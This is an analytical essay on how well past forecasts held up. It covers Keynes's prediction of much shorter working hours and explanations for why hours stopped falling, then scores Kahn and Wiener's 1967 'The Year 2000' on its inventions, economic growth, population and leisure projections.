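Friedman concedes that unequal growth is only part of the explanation. Median family income still rose by 0.6 per cent a year between 1973 and its 2007 peak, which should have led people to work somewhat less. He therefore adds other reasons why people might prefer spending more to working less.

One explanation is rivalry for status, which Keynes conceded might be insatiable but then set aside. If much of what people buy is meant to keep up with their neighbours, eightfold growth leaves them no nearer to having enough. In a 2024 paper that borrows Keynes's title, *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Jörg Bibow adds that leisure has become an industry, so people now compete in how they spend their free time and have to earn the money for it. This is a good objection to Keynes's theory but a poor explanation of what changed in the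 1970s, since people compared themselves with their neighbours throughout the century and a half in which hours were falling.

Habit also has trouble explaining why working hours stopped falling. People enjoy higher consumption for a while, then get used to it and need a further increase to feel the same pleasure. Friedman says later research has extensively confirmed this. But people were already adapting this way throughout the long fall in hours, and it is hard to see why the effect would suddenly become strong enough to stop that fall. He makes the same objection to explanations based on slow-moving customs and institutions.

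New goods are a more serious problem for Keynes, because they can enlarge the list of absolute needs. Nearly half of American households had a telephone by 1930, but someone could still live comfortably without one. Once nearly everyone had a telephone, a household without one was cut off. Cars also became necessities in places where cities spread out on the assumption that everyone could drive. Friedman calls these *network effects*, in which a luxury becomes a necessity because other people have it. They explain why a person in 2025 can't simply choose a 1930 standard of living and work fifteen hours a week to pay for it.

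It is less clear that new goods make people work more overall. *Technological progress, the supply of hours worked, and the consumption-leisure complementarity* argues the opposite: free time becomes more valuable when there are more things to do with it, such as watching television, so people work fewer hours as their incomes rise. New goods also arrived throughout the period, and Friedman points out that nobody has shown that their variety began to grow faster just as income growth slowed.

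Work also became less unpleasant. In 1870 about three-fifths of American workers were farmers, farm hands, manual labourers or domestic servants, and hardly any are today. More than a third are now professionals or managers, up from under 5 per cent in 1870. Epstein and Kimball's *The Decline of Drudgery and The Paradox of Hard Work* models how this affects hours. In the model, people care about pay and also about what work is like, including the effort it takes and the comfort of the workplace. As firms become more productive, they can offer better pay and better conditions. Higher pay encourages people to work less if the income effect is stronger than the substitution effect, while better conditions encourage them to work more, so hours can stay roughly constant.

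The distribution argument does not explain why the well paid work long hours, but pleasanter work could, since they tend to have the most interesting jobs. This explanation also contradicts Keynes's assumption that people would want only enough work to keep them contented. However, the result shows only that pleasanter jobs could have stopped hours from falling, and does not measure how much of the halt they caused. Friedman objects that the move from fields and factory floors to offices was well under way long before the 1970s. He also doubts the suggestion that Americans now look to the workplace for the company and identity they once found in churches and clubs, because the evidence is uneven and does not date the change closely enough.

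### Why Europeans work less than Americans

Germany and France have much the same technology and consumer goods as the United States, and in 1950 their working hours were not unusually short. Since then, hours per person of working age have fallen steeply in both countries, faster than the average for rich countries, while American hours have stayed roughly level. Habit, status and new goods can't explain this gap unless their influence is much stronger in the United States. Bibow notes that output per hour is similar in the United States and the leading western European economies, so the higher American income per head largely reflects more work.

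The economists Edward Prescott and Richard Rogerson attribute the gap to taxes, which rose in Europe relative to the United States. If the woman on $40 an hour pays half of any extra earnings in tax, an hour off costs her $20 rather than $40. If the government returns the money in pensions, schools and health care, she is not much poorer, so she has little reason to make up the loss by working more. Boppart and Krusell accept that taxes could have this effect, but in their model American taxes would have had to fall to keep hours level while productivity grew, and would have to go on falling, which can't continue for ever. They do think the timing is roughly right, because American hours seemed to be falling before the Reagan tax cuts of the 1980s.

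Bibow calls the tax explanation "simple but uncompelling". He puts more weight on institutions: European countries generally have larger welfare states, cheaper university education, stronger protection for workers and less unequal pay. A parent who does not have to save for university fees or medical bills can better afford to work less. His account also supports Friedman's. Inequality grew in nearly all rich countries, so it is hard to use as an explanation for one country alone, but it grew more in the United States.

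Part of the European decline may reflect recovery from the war. In one version of Boppart and Krusell's model, people in a country with little capital work more than the long-run trend while they rebuild, and their hours then fall quickly. Boppart and Krusell suggest that this happened in France and Germany after 1945. Nobody can say with much confidence how large each cause is, because there are few countries to compare and their taxes, welfare and pay all differ together. Still, the gap in hours between countries is hard to reconcile with Keynes's assumption that people would choose more leisure once their country was rich enough.

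### Leisure over a whole lifetime

So far all the comparisons have used the week or the year. Crafts argues that this misses the form in which people took much of their leisure, which was retirement. He calculates how many hours a man aged 20 could expect to spend at work over the rest of his life, and how many he could expect to have for everything else. Allowing eight hours a day for sleep leaves 5,844 waking hours a year, so

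$$\text{paid work} = (\text{years left to live} - \text{years of retirement}) \times \text{hours worked a year}$$

In 1931 a British man of 20 could expect to live another 47.1 years, including 4.66 in retirement. Working 2,500 hours a year for the other 42.44 years comes to 106,100 hours. In 2011 he could expect to live another 59.4 years, including 16.37 in retirement. Working 1,840 hours a year for the other 43.03 years comes to about 79,200 hours. Subtracting work from all waking hours leaves 169,152 hours in 1931 and 267,959 in 2011, a rise of 58.4 per cent. The remaining hours include both leisure and *home production*, meaning unpaid work such as cooking and cleaning.

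Keynes did not forecast working hours over a lifetime, so Crafts constructed a forecast from what informed people believed in the 1930s. Demographers then expected death rates at older ages to stay the same, so Crafts used the 1961 life table, which is close to what they predicted. He also assumed that everyone would work 780 hours a year until 65 and then stop, and that men would do no more housework than before.

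| Expected hours for a British man aged 20 | 1931 | 2011 | Reconstructed Keynes forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 106,100 | 79,175 | 35,233 |
| Home production | 12,183 | 44,496 | 13,025 |
| Leisure | 156,969 | 223,463 | 245,695 |
| Leisure and home production together | 169,152 | 267,959 | 258,720 |

In the reconstructed forecast, leisure and home production together rise by 53.0 per cent, less than men's actual gain of 58.4 per cent. Leisure alone rose by less than forecast, 42.4 per cent compared with 56.5. The comparison for leisure alone is less certain because there are no British time diaries for 1931, so Crafts assumed that men then did half as much housework as in 1971. If they did a quarter or three-quarters as much, the actual rise would be 37 or 48 per cent, still well below the forecast.

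The reconstruction implies 45.2 years of work (35,233 hours at 780 hours a year), slightly more than the 45 years between ages 20 and 65, and some men die before 65. At 780 hours a year, the discrepancy hardly matters, since removing five years of work would raise the forecast increase only from 53.0 to 55.3 per cent.

The first comparison is a poor defence of the fifteen-hour week. The man of 2011 expects about 53,000 more waking hours than the man in Keynes's forecast and works about 44,000 more, so he has more free time only because he lives longer. Keynes was predicting how people would choose between money and free time, and lifetime work fell by a quarter, whereas his forecast implied a fall of two-thirds. Crafts's main estimates also assume that each year's death rates would stay constant. Men who were 20 in 1931 lived longer than those rates implied, and when Crafts allows for this,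 expected retirement rises by 8.0 years rather than 11.7.

Measuring leisure over a lifetime helps explain why the rich work long hours. British men with degrees work more hours a year than men with no qualifications, but they can expect about 5.5 more years of retirement and some 42,000 more hours of leisure over their lives. Some of the leisure they seem to refuse is postponed, by choice or good luck.

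### What Keynes's theory left out

Crafts's calculation, like Keynes's forecast, covers men only. About 10 per cent of married women in Britain had jobs in 1931 and 49 per cent in 1971. Educated opinion in the 1930s saw a wife's job as a sign of hardship, so Keynes would probably have expected such jobs to disappear as families grew richer. American figures that Crafts cites, for people aged 25 to 54, show how much this matters:

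| Hours a week | Men, 1930 | Men, 1970 | Women, 1930 | Women, 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 44.7 | 40.1 | 10.1 | 15.7 |
| Home production | 5.8 | 12.0 | 45.9 | 39.1 |

An average man and an average woman together did 54.8 hours of paid work a week in 1930 and 55.8 in 1970. Their unpaid work hardly changed either. The slump had already begun in 1930 and may have lowered the first figure a little. Even so, the shorter working week of those decades largely reflected paid work shifting from men to women in this age group, and housework from women to men, rather than progress towards Keynes's forecast.

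Keynes also left out the distribution of income and work. He treated growth in average income as if the typical family would receive it, and he assumed that people would share out the remaining work. In 1965 the British economist James Meade, whom Friedman contrasts with Keynes, imagined automated industries employing only a small proportion of the population. The owners of the machines would receive most of the income, and everyone else would compete for badly paid work as servants. Under those conditions, lower demand for labour would not give anyone a comfortable fifteen-hour week.

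Longer lives make shorter working hours harder to afford, because people have to save for retirement while they are still working. A British man of 65 could expect to live another 11.4 years in 1931 and 18.3 in 2011, so he needed about 1.6 times the savings to support the same yearly spending. Crafts gives the example of a man of 55 who considers working half-time for his last ten years, in a pension scheme that pays two-thirds of final salary. He would lose five years' full-time pay before retiring. Because his final salary would be halved, his pension would also be lower by a third of full-time pay in every year of retirement. The total cost is 8.8 years' pay with the life expectancy of 1931 and 11.0 with that of 2011.

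## Kahn and Wiener in 1967: one hundred inventions expected by 2000

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred forecasts, all for the year 2000, so a reader can calculate the share that came true. Keynes's essay contains about four forecasts, some with no clear date.

Kahn was a physicist who made his name at the RAND Corporation, then the US Air Force's research organisation, by writing about how to fight and survive a nuclear war. In 1961 he co-founded the Hudson Institute, a policy research centre in New York State. Its clients included the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Department of Defense, according to *The Shape of Tomorrow*, Time's review of Kahn and Wiener's book *The Year 2000*. Wiener was a sociologist on the institute's research staff. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes the book as five years of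 the institute's work "cobbled together". The book made Kahn the best-known futurist of his day, and his biographer B. Bruce-Briggs called it the most important work in the field.

### How the list was made

The hundred items range from business computers to artificial moons that would light large areas at night. Kahn and Wiener also printed the list in their Daedalus essay, where they explained its order. They thought most people would welcome the first 25 items, such as better weather forecasts and fewer hereditary defects. The next 25 were controversial and included new propaganda techniques and drugs to control personality. They added the last 50 partly because they found them interesting, and partly to show that anyone could fairly easily list a hundred "almost certain" and "very significant" innovations.

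Keynes derived his forecasts from growth rates and a theory of needs. In their essay, Kahn and Wiener gave no argument for individual items, and thanked four people for suggestions. In the book, their rule was to include an item if one could find "a responsible opinion" that it was very likely to arrive before 2000, usually long before. This rule is loose because somebody competent is optimistic about almost any invention under discussion, so the list reflects the optimists' views without their colleagues' doubts.

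Kahn and Wiener put 25 "less likely but important possibilities" in a separate list, which matters for judging how confident they were in the main list of one hundred.

### Albright's panel

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate the hundred items. They came from a range of scientific fields in industry and universities, and each worked independently, using a five-point scale:

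1. "Bingo": a truly remarkable prediction that came true.
2. "Okay": a good prediction that came true.
3. "Not yet": it might still happen.
4. "Oops": just wrong.
5. "What?": as in "What were they thinking?"

Albright averaged the eight ratings for each item and counted the item as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45 per cent passed.

The rule is stricter than it looks, because the scale measures both whether a prediction came true and how impressive it was. Suppose seven judges rate an item "Okay" and the eighth says "Not yet":

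$$\frac{7 \times 2 + 3}{8} = 2.125$$

The item fails, although seven of the eight judges thought it had come true. An unremarkable success passed only if the judges were unanimous or if a "Bingo" from one judge cancelled each "Not yet". So the 45 per cent may well understate the share of items that most of the judges thought had happened. Muehlhauser notes that averaging ranks like these is technically improper. He guesses that it made little difference overall, but he did not have the individual ratings to check.

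The four best-rated and four worst-rated items were:

| Best rated | Worst rated |
|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication for homes and businesses, both local and worldwide | Human hibernation for months or years |
| Pervasive use of computers in business | Nuclear explosives for digging, mining and generating power |
| Television broadcasts direct from satellites to homes | Cheap and reasonably effective ground-based missile defence |
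| Lasers for measuring, cutting, welding, communicating and other uses | Human hibernation for hours or days |

Albright also divided the items into nine fields. The panel judged about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication correct, but no more than about 50 per cent in any other field. The Bell Labs abstract of the study lists the other eight fields as infrastructure and transportation, health and humans, materials, defence, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle.

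Between fifteen and twenty of Kahn and Wiener's hundred items plainly concern computers or communication. If 80 per cent of those were correct, and 45 per cent of the whole list was, then only 36 to 39 per cent of the other items were correct.

### Why the computing forecasts did better

Albright's explanation is that computing and communication equipment was already becoming steadily more capable and cheaper in 1967. He says falling costs make it cheaper to innovate, so more people can experiment and learn, and their contributions keep the trend going. He advises forecasters to look for such trends in the technologies that an invention depends on. The Bell Labs abstract suggests Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, as one possible reason.

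In a separate study of many technology forecasts, Fye (2013) also found that those about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from the data.

Albright's explanation is plausible, but it has the benefit of hindsight. The economist John Kay came across the Daedalus list in the 1990s and drew a different lesson from it. In *The future is not what it used to be*, Kay (1998) argues that Kahn and Wiener went wrong by projecting the historic pace of change in transport, materials and medicines, which then slowed. In 1939 people normally crossed the Atlantic by ocean liner. Thirty years later they could cross by jet in six hours, and thirty years after that it still took six hours. A forecaster in 1967 who looked for a sustained trend would have found an excellent one in the speed of travel and expected giant supersonic jets by 2000, as Kahn and Wiener did.

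So looking for sustained trends would not have been enough to separate computers from aircraft. The other half of Albright's test, falling cost, is more useful, since few people can afford to experiment with supersonic airliners. But he based the test on the same hundred items he used it to explain, so it would have to work on a different list before anyone could rely on it.

Kay also found a large omission within electronics. Kahn and Wiener foresaw fax machines, real-time banking and perhaps "two-way pocket phones", but in his view they missed miniaturisation and the possibility that people would own computers instead of using terminals connected to a huge central one. This is a little harsh, because although the list includes time-shared computers that homes would pay for by use, it also includes a home computer that would run the household and communicate with the outside world. They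 were right about much of what people would do with computers but less clear about what kind of machine would do it, a difference that a hit rate doesn't capture.

### Other counts of the same predictions

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) calls Albright's study unique at a horizon of 33 years, so there is no second formal panel to compare it with. Informal counts range from about a third to about a half.

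The futurist Andy Hines judged that 49 per cent of the hundred items had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25 per cent were close. Counting the near misses as hits would raise his total to 74 per cent, so the result depends heavily on how a scorer treats partly correct predictions. Albright's scale had no category for them, and his judges had to choose between "Okay" and something worse. Hines had already read Albright's paper, so the agreement between their main figures is weaker evidence than agreement between independent scorers would be. A writer for the political blog Power Line recalls in *Annals of Inane Predictions* (2015) that he scored the book's predictions around 2000 and found only about a third of them right.

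### Were Kahn and Wiener overconfident?

After stating their rule for including items, Kahn and Wiener added that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser considers two readings of this remark. Kahn and Wiener may have expected 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations to happen by 2000. Or they may have meant only that 90 to 95 of them each had a "great likelihood" of happening, which could be as low as 65 per cent.

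He prefers the stronger reading because Kahn and Wiener described the 25 items on their "less likely" list as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". An even-money bet has a 50 per cent chance of success, and a factor of five either way gives a range from 17 per cent (odds of five to one against) to 83 per cent (five to one on). If every item on the main list was more likely than any on the "less likely" list, Kahn and Wiener must have given each of the hundred innovations more than an 83 per cent chance.

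This argument depends on the probabilities of the items on the two lists not overlapping, and Kahn and Wiener may not have been so exact. If they thought the hundred items had a 75 per cent chance on average and the 25 had 50 per cent, they could have called the 25 "substantially less likely" even with some overlap. Their Daedalus essay is better evidence for Muehlhauser's conclusion, because they introduced the list there as areas in which innovation "will almost certainly occur".

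Kahn and Wiener wrote that the book was not an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser replies that it contains hundreds of statements that read most naturally as predictions. The disclaimer suits their scenarios, but it is hard to apply to a list of innovations that the book calls "very likely". A 1967 newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, took the list at face value, describing pocket telephones, home computers, programmed dreams and artificial moons as innovations "likely in the next 33 years".

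On the stronger reading, Kahn and Wiener were badly calibrated. Muehlhauser compares them with untrained people answering general knowledge questions, who are right 70 to 80 per cent of the time when they claim to be 90 per cent sure. The Brier score, on which lower is better, puts a number on the error. If Kahn and Wiener gave every item a 90 per cent chance and 45 per cent came true, their score is

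$$0.45 \times (0.9-1)^2 + 0.55 \times (0.9-0)^2 = 0.45$$

Someone who said "50 per cent" to every item would have scored 0.25. The result depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener really were and on who does the counting:

| Chance given to every item | 45% came true (Albright) | 49% came true (Hines) | 74% came true (Hines, with near misses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| 65% | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
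| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A forecaster who is 90 per cent sure of every item does better than the 50 per cent rule only if more than 70 per cent of the items come true. Kahn and Wiener pass that mark if near misses count as hits, but even then they look about as overconfident as ordinary people answering quiz questions. On Albright's count, they do worse than the 50 per cent rule even if they meant only 65 per cent. They were therefore overconfident on either reading of their remark, but Muehlhauser's verdict of "hugely overconfident" requires both the stronger reading and a strict count. Their confidence was not far wrong in computing and communication, where about 80 per cent of the items came true and a forecaster who was 90 per cent sure would have scored 0.17.

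All these scores treat the items as clear claims, but many are not. In the Daedalus version, 21 of the hundred begin with the word "New", as in "New techniques in adult education", and it is hard to imagine 33 years passing without any. Albright's judges agreed most about plainly worded items, such as satellite broadcasts to home receivers, and least about vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit or learning physical skills. They also differed greatly in how many items they thought had happened, so another panel might have produced a noticeably different total.

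The scores also can't show how much Kahn and Wiener knew that other people did not. Muehlhauser knows of no poll from 1967 that asked experts how likely each of the hundred innovations was. The hit rates of earlier forecasts are a rough substitute. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that less than half of American technology predictions from those years had come true or were coming true, which makes Kahn and Wiener's 45 per cent look ordinary. But those forecasters chose different inventions and had different deadlines.

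Daniel Bell, who chaired the commission for which Kahn and Wiener wrote their essay, was more cautious. He wrote in the same issue of Daedalus that no reliable method of forecasting existed, even for technology. He expected the gadgets of the United States in 2000 to be more like those of 1967 than different. Bell's own odds on the hundred items would have been a much better baseline than 50 per cent, but he did not publish any.

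## Kahn and Wiener's economy, politics and daily life of the year 2000

The hundred inventions fill only a few pages of *The Year 2000*. Most of the book is about the future wealth of countries, which of them would dominate, and how people would spend their time. Kahn and Wiener had an explicit method for these subjects.

### Thirteen trends and a standard world

Kahn and Wiener started from the "basic, long-term multifold trend" of Western society, which they split into thirteen parts in their Daedalus essay. The first is an increasingly "Sensate" culture, the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin's term for one that is worldly, practical and pleasure-seeking rather than religious or heroic. Several others are easy to measure: population, industrialisation, affluence and leisure, the growth of cities, education, and the decline of farming and mining as occupations. In others, science accumulates,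 research becomes an organised activity, weapons grow more destructive, change speeds up, and elites become more middle-class, bureaucratic and "meritocratic". The thirteenth part is the spread of the other twelve to more of the world.

The cultural part of the trend is hard to refute, because Kahn and Wiener traced it back seven or eight centuries and treated even Puritanism, Stalinism and Hitlerism as countercurrents. It is difficult to imagine any event in the 33 years of the forecast that would have counted as a break in the trend.

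Kahn and Wiener then looked back at the periods 1900–33 and 1933–66 and asked what a sensible person would have expected at the start of each. The exercise counted against their own method, since they conceded that probably nobody speculating in 1900 or 1933 would have predicted most of the main events, including two world wars, the Depression, the fall of five dynasties and the end of the colonial empires.

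Finally, they extended statistics such as population, literacy, energy and national output to 2000, choosing extrapolations that fitted both the multifold trend and current expectations. The result was their surprise-free projection, which they defined as one that seems "less surprising than any other specific possibility". They combined the most likely predictions into a "standard world" and sorted its countries by yearly income per head, from pre-industrial ($50 to $200) to post-industrial (above about $4,000). They admitted that some of their choices were almost arbitrary, because over such long periods there may be no course of events that looks much more likely than the others.

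They described eight "canonical variations" on the standard world. Two had more cooperation between countries, three were more inward-looking, and three were in greater disarray. Within these groups, the worlds differed mainly in whether Communism was fading or dynamic, and whether Europe or Japan was rising.

Kahn and Wiener varied the politics of their eight futures but hardly changed the economics. In every one they assumed more or less sustained growth for all the major nations and most minor ones, with only a few minor changes to the borders of the older states. They used roughly the same chart for the ten largest economies in all eight. They thought it reasonable to suppose that a more integrated world would grow faster, but did not build this into the variations.

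### Population and output against the results

Their population figures were mostly good:

| | Projected for 2000 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| World | 6.4 billion | 6.1 billion |
| China | 1,300 million | about 1,260 million |
| India | 1,000 million | about 1,060 million |
| Soviet Union | 350 million | about 290 million in its successor states |
| United States | 320 million | 281 million |
| Japan | 120 million | 127 million |

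The world population figure implies growth of about 1.9 per cent a year from 1965, and the actual rate was about 1.7. Kahn and Wiener were right to expect a slowdown. DeLong's *The Reality of Economic Growth* puts yearly growth at 1.9 per cent in 1950–75 and 1.6 per cent in 1975–2000. Kahn and Wiener's figure for the American population was 14 per cent too high, but the Census Bureau did little better. According to National Journal's *False Prophets* (1999), the bureau projected in 1967 that the population in 2000 would be between 282.6 and 361.4 million, and the 2000 census count fell just below that range.

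Output is harder to compare because the essay gives figures in 1965 dollars for the United States, but for most other countries it gives only an income class, which sets a minimum. The next table shows yearly output per head in 1965 dollars. The results are rounded estimates, found by multiplying each 1965 figure by the growth in real output per head recorded in historical national accounts. The starting figure for Western Europe comes from a talk Kahn gave at Tufts University in the late 1960s, which the American Archive of Public Broadcasting lists as *Public Affairs; Herman Kahn*.

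| | 1965 | Projected for 2000 | Growth a year assumed | Actual, 2000 | Actual growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $3,560 | under $5,000 to over $15,000 | 1.0% to 4.2% | about $7,700 | 2.2% |
| Richest parts of Western Europe | about $2,000 | over $4,000 | over 2.0% | a little over $4,000 | about 2.2% |
| Japan | under $1,000 | over $4,000 | over 4.0% | up to $3,500 | about 3.6% |
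| Soviet Union | about $1,500 | over $4,000 | over 2.8% | about $1,500 | about zero |
| China | $50 to $200 | $200 to $600 | 3% to 4% | over 4 times its 1965 level | over 4% |

The rate for China assumes that it would keep roughly its old position within the next income class.

American output per head fell within Kahn and Wiener's range, but the range was so wide that a miss was very unlikely. Their "best estimate" of total output was close to the top of a range that ran to nearly $4,000 billion. Divided among 320 million people, that estimate is between $10,000 and $12,500 each, which is 30 to 60 per cent too high. American output per head had grown by about 1.8 per cent a year since 1870. A naive forecast extending that rate to 2000 would have been about $6,650, which is 14 per cent too low but clearly better than their best estimate.

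They were also too hopeful about West Germany. Their chart put its output in 2000 between $316 billion and $732 billion, which required growth of roughly 3 to 5.5 per cent a year. The western part of Germany grew by about 2.5 per cent a year, so even the lowest figure was too high.

Over 35 years, one extra percentage point of growth a year raises output by about 40 per cent. Kahn and Wiener overestimated growth, probably in part because they wrote after twenty exceptional years and expected more of the same. By contrast, Fogel (2005) found that economists' forecasts at the end of the Second World War were uniformly too pessimistic, with many economists expecting stagnation.

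Kahn and Wiener were right about some smaller economies. They put South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Malaysia in the "mass-consumption" class, just below post-industrial, when most of these places were still poor. Their forecast for Britain became less accurate when they revised it. The essay groups Britain with France and West Germany, but the book puts it in a lower group with the Soviet Union, as Patheos' *What will life be like . . . in the year 2000?* (2017) points out. In 2000 British output per head was close to French and German levels.

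Kahn and Wiener's ranking of the powers was partly right. According to Time's review of their book, they expected the United States and Russia to remain the only superpowers and Japan to rise from fifth to third among industrial nations. By 2000 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Russia's economy was smaller than that of the Netherlands at market exchange rates. Japan ranked second on that measure and China sixth. Adjusted for price differences between countries, Japan's economy did rank third, but behind the United States and China rather than the United States and the Soviet Union.

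Kahn and Wiener also expected few wars over territory among the established states. This was true of the great powers, but not of Yugoslavia. National Journal mocks Kahn for writing that as many as 50 countries might have access to nuclear weapons by the 1990s, and says he was "off by 42". Kahn was describing a possibility rather than making a forecast, but his figure was still far too high.

### Japan the coming superstate

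In 1967 Kahn expected Japan to come third. Three years later, in *The Emerging Japanese Superstate*, he argued that Japan could grow with a speed "unlikely to be surpassed in the period at issue" and might have the world's largest national product late in the twentieth century or early in the twenty-first, according to an extract in Papers Past.

In 1970 Japanese output was about a fifth of American output at market exchange rates. To draw level by 2000, Japan had to grow faster than the United States by a margin *d* that satisfies

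$$(1+d)^{30} = 5$$

which makes *d* about 5.5 per cent a year. American output grew by about 3.3 per cent a year over those decades, so Japan would have needed about 9 per cent. That may have seemed modest in 1970, because the Japanese economy had just grown by more than 10 per cent a year for five years running. Kahn in effect assumed that the best years of a country catching up with richer ones could continue for another thirty.

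Japan's high growth rates soon ended, and from 1970 to 2000 its economy grew at roughly the same rate as that of the United States. Adjusted for purchasing power, Japanese output was about a third of the American total at both dates. At market exchange rates it rose from a fifth to about a half, but only because the yen rose sharply. Kahn was also wrong that no country would grow faster than Japan. China did so from about 1980, and the economic historian Angus Maddison describes a "major surge" there that has steadily raised Asia's share of world income.

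Kahn hedged his claim with "might well" and left open whether wealth would make Japan the main influence on the century's politics. But the example shows how quickly a surprise-free projection can change, since Kahn revised his picture of the next century after Japan had a few more good years between 1967 and 1970.

### The 1,100-hour year

Kahn and Wiener thought that people in the post-industrial countries would take much of their wealth as free time. One table in the book sets out a "leisure-oriented" society, with a working day of 7.5 hours, a four-day week, ten public holidays and thirteen weeks of vacation. That leaves 147 working days:

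$$7.5 \times 147 \approx 1{,}100 \text{ hours a year}$$

American workers averaged a little over 1,800 hours in 2000. The five-day week was still normal, and vacations were far shorter than thirteen weeks. Allegretto, of the Economic Policy Institute, reports that employees received an average of 8.9 days of vacation after a year in a job and just over three weeks after ten years.

The 1,100-hour year was one of several patterns in the book, some with a five-day week, so it is fairer to treat it as a scenario than as a forecast, but Time presented the four-day week simply as Kahn and Wiener's projection. The 1,100-hour figure was a much worse guide than a trend line. Americans worked roughly 1,950 hours a year in 1965. If their hours had fallen by 0.4 per cent a year, the long-run average that Boppart and Krusell found for rich countries, they would have worked about 1,700 hours in 2000.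 Assuming no change from 1965 would also have been far more accurate than predicting 1,100 hours.

Europe came nearer to the forecast. According to CEPR's *Give Me A Break*, the law in Austria, Denmark, Finland, France and Spain guaranteed 30 days of paid leave in 2000. Kahn and Wiener's thirteen weeks off from a four-day week would be 52 days.

As with Keynes's forecasts, more leisure would have meant less income. If Americans in 2000 had worked the projected 1,100 hours a year at their actual output per hour, output per head would have been about $4,600 in 1965 dollars, only 30 per cent more than in 1965. Family income also fell short of the projection. Time reported a projected median of $21,000, which would have been triple the 1965 level if the figure was in 1965 dollars, like the rest of the study. The actual median in 2000 was roughly $9,000 to $11,000 in 1965 dollars, depending on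 the price index.

Kahn's reasons for expecting leisure resemble Keynes's idea that people would satisfy their absolute needs. At Tufts he said that a hippie could live on $10 a week, and that a month of night shifts at the post office paid $500, enough to live on for about a year. His arithmetic may well have been right, but few people wanted to live on so little. He expected that within thirty years religion, tradition, national security and the need to earn a living would no longer restrain people much. He thought Americans might then adopt the ideal of the gentleman, who masters many difficult skills, "none of which are useful".

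In their Daedalus essay, Kahn and Wiener also expected people to value work, achievement and advancement less. The hours Americans worked are weak evidence against this, because people can work long hours without admiring work. But earning a living was clearly still a concern in 2000.

Kahn and Wiener were right that services would dominate employment in the post-industrial economy. They also expected businesses to stop being the main source of innovation, but American companies still carried out about three-quarters of the country's research and development in 2000.

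Kahn and Wiener predicted that about half of all Americans would live in three urban strips. "Boswash", from Boston to Washington, would have a little under 80 million people, and "Sansan", on the Californian coast, perhaps 20 million or more. In 2000, Boswash had about 50 million people, and Southern California, from Santa Barbara to San Diego, had close to 20 million.

Kahn's most specific guess about family life was that, if a cheap pill let parents choose a child's sex, births in India might reach 99 boys to every girl before the ratio swung back. No such pill arrived, but ultrasound let parents find out the sex of a fetus and abort girls. India's 2001 census counted 927 girls for every 1,000 boys under seven, so Kahn had noticed a real danger but greatly overstated its size.

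### Four surprises

A surprise-free projection leaves out surprises by design, so the fair test is whether Kahn and Wiener discussed the main ones in their eight variations or in their long list of events the projection ruled out.

Kahn and Wiener did consider slower growth. "Economic stagnation" is on the list, and the book has sections on a major depression and on a stagnating world. But those sections are in a chapter of "nightmares", separate from the variations. They were confident because they thought governments had learned how to keep their economies stable and growing. They wrote that they would have been less hopeful if the post-war years had swung between boom and slump as the years between the wars did. They were partly right, since no slump on the scale of the 1930s followed. But avoiding depressions was not enough to sustain the growth rates of the 1950s and 1960s, and after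 1973 growth in output per head fell by more than half in Japan and Western Europe.

None of Kahn and Wiener's scenarios included a Soviet collapse, although two of the variations have an eroded Communist movement and the book sketches a world in which both the United States and the Soviet Union decline. Patheos says they expected the Soviet Union to stay Communist, threaten the West less and allow its satellites some independence. That fairly describes the late 1980s but not 1991. Few people did better, but the historian Robert Conquest, quoted in National Journal, wrote in 1960 that the Soviet regime "must evolve or perish" and that a decade or two might bring enormous changes. He was early, but he had recognized that the regime could collapse.

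China is the strangest case. Kahn and Wiener's list of surprises includes an "economically dynamic China, with 10 per cent annual growth rate", which is almost exactly what happened, yet none of their eight variations is about China. They noticed that people of Chinese culture had prospered wherever they had gone "except in China", and that several culturally Chinese economies were growing by about 8 per cent a year. This might have led them to ask what would happen if China changed its policies. They judged a return to its historical eminence unlikely or at best an open question, though they mentioned China among the possible new great powers of the early twenty-first century.

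Kahn and Wiener largely missed the change in women's work. It is absent from their thirteen trends, their list of surprises and their variations. The book contains tables of the female labour force by age, but the heading of another table appears to put 40 per cent of the population of a post-industrial society in the labour force, barely more than in 1965. By 2000 the actual share was about half. Between 1965 and 2000, the proportion of American women who had a job or were looking for one rose from 39 to 60 per cent. It was possible to imagine such a change in 1967. According to National Journal, the anthropologist Margaret Mead foresaw a narrowing gap between the roles of men and women in a paper for the same commission.

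### Kahn's defence

Kahn and Wiener's disclaimer that they were not trying to predict is also their defence here. The book's last chapter lists nine objectives for such research, starting with stretching the imagination, and accurate prediction is not among them. At Tufts, Kahn said that one reason for doing such studies was play, and that he and his colleagues did not yet do them well enough to trust the guidance they got. He also told the commission that someone who merely describes the future and is wrong bears less responsibility than someone who recommends a policy.

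Some of the tables fit this defence. Kahn and Wiener called their ranking of countries "rather impressionistic" and said they would not care to defend its order in detail. But their chart of the ten largest economies is a forecast in the ordinary sense, because it shows the points that these countries "seem most likely to reach by the year 2000", each with a range of "reasonable uncertainty".

The Hudson Institute also put such projections to practical use. Its *Hudson Standard World #1*, a later surprise-free projection for 1975–2000, was part of the institute's Corporate Environment Study. A company deciding whether to build a factory needs growth projections that do more than stimulate the imagination.

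Others valued the method itself. The futurist Alvin Toffler reprinted the book's section on the use of scenarios in *The Futurists* (1972). One test of this defence is whether the book prepared its readers. Kahn and Wiener warned, in a passage quoted by *Time*, that a world as "intellectually unprepared" as in 1929, 1941 and 1947 would suffer very unpleasant surprises. Their list of excluded events was good preparation because it covered stagnation, revolution and a booming China. The eight variations were much less useful because they all assumed the same economic growth.

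Kahn and Wiener already had the figures for a ninth scenario, one of slow growth. At the low end of their range, Americans in 2000 would have been at most 40 per cent richer than in 1965, so thirteen weeks of vacation would hardly have been a concern.

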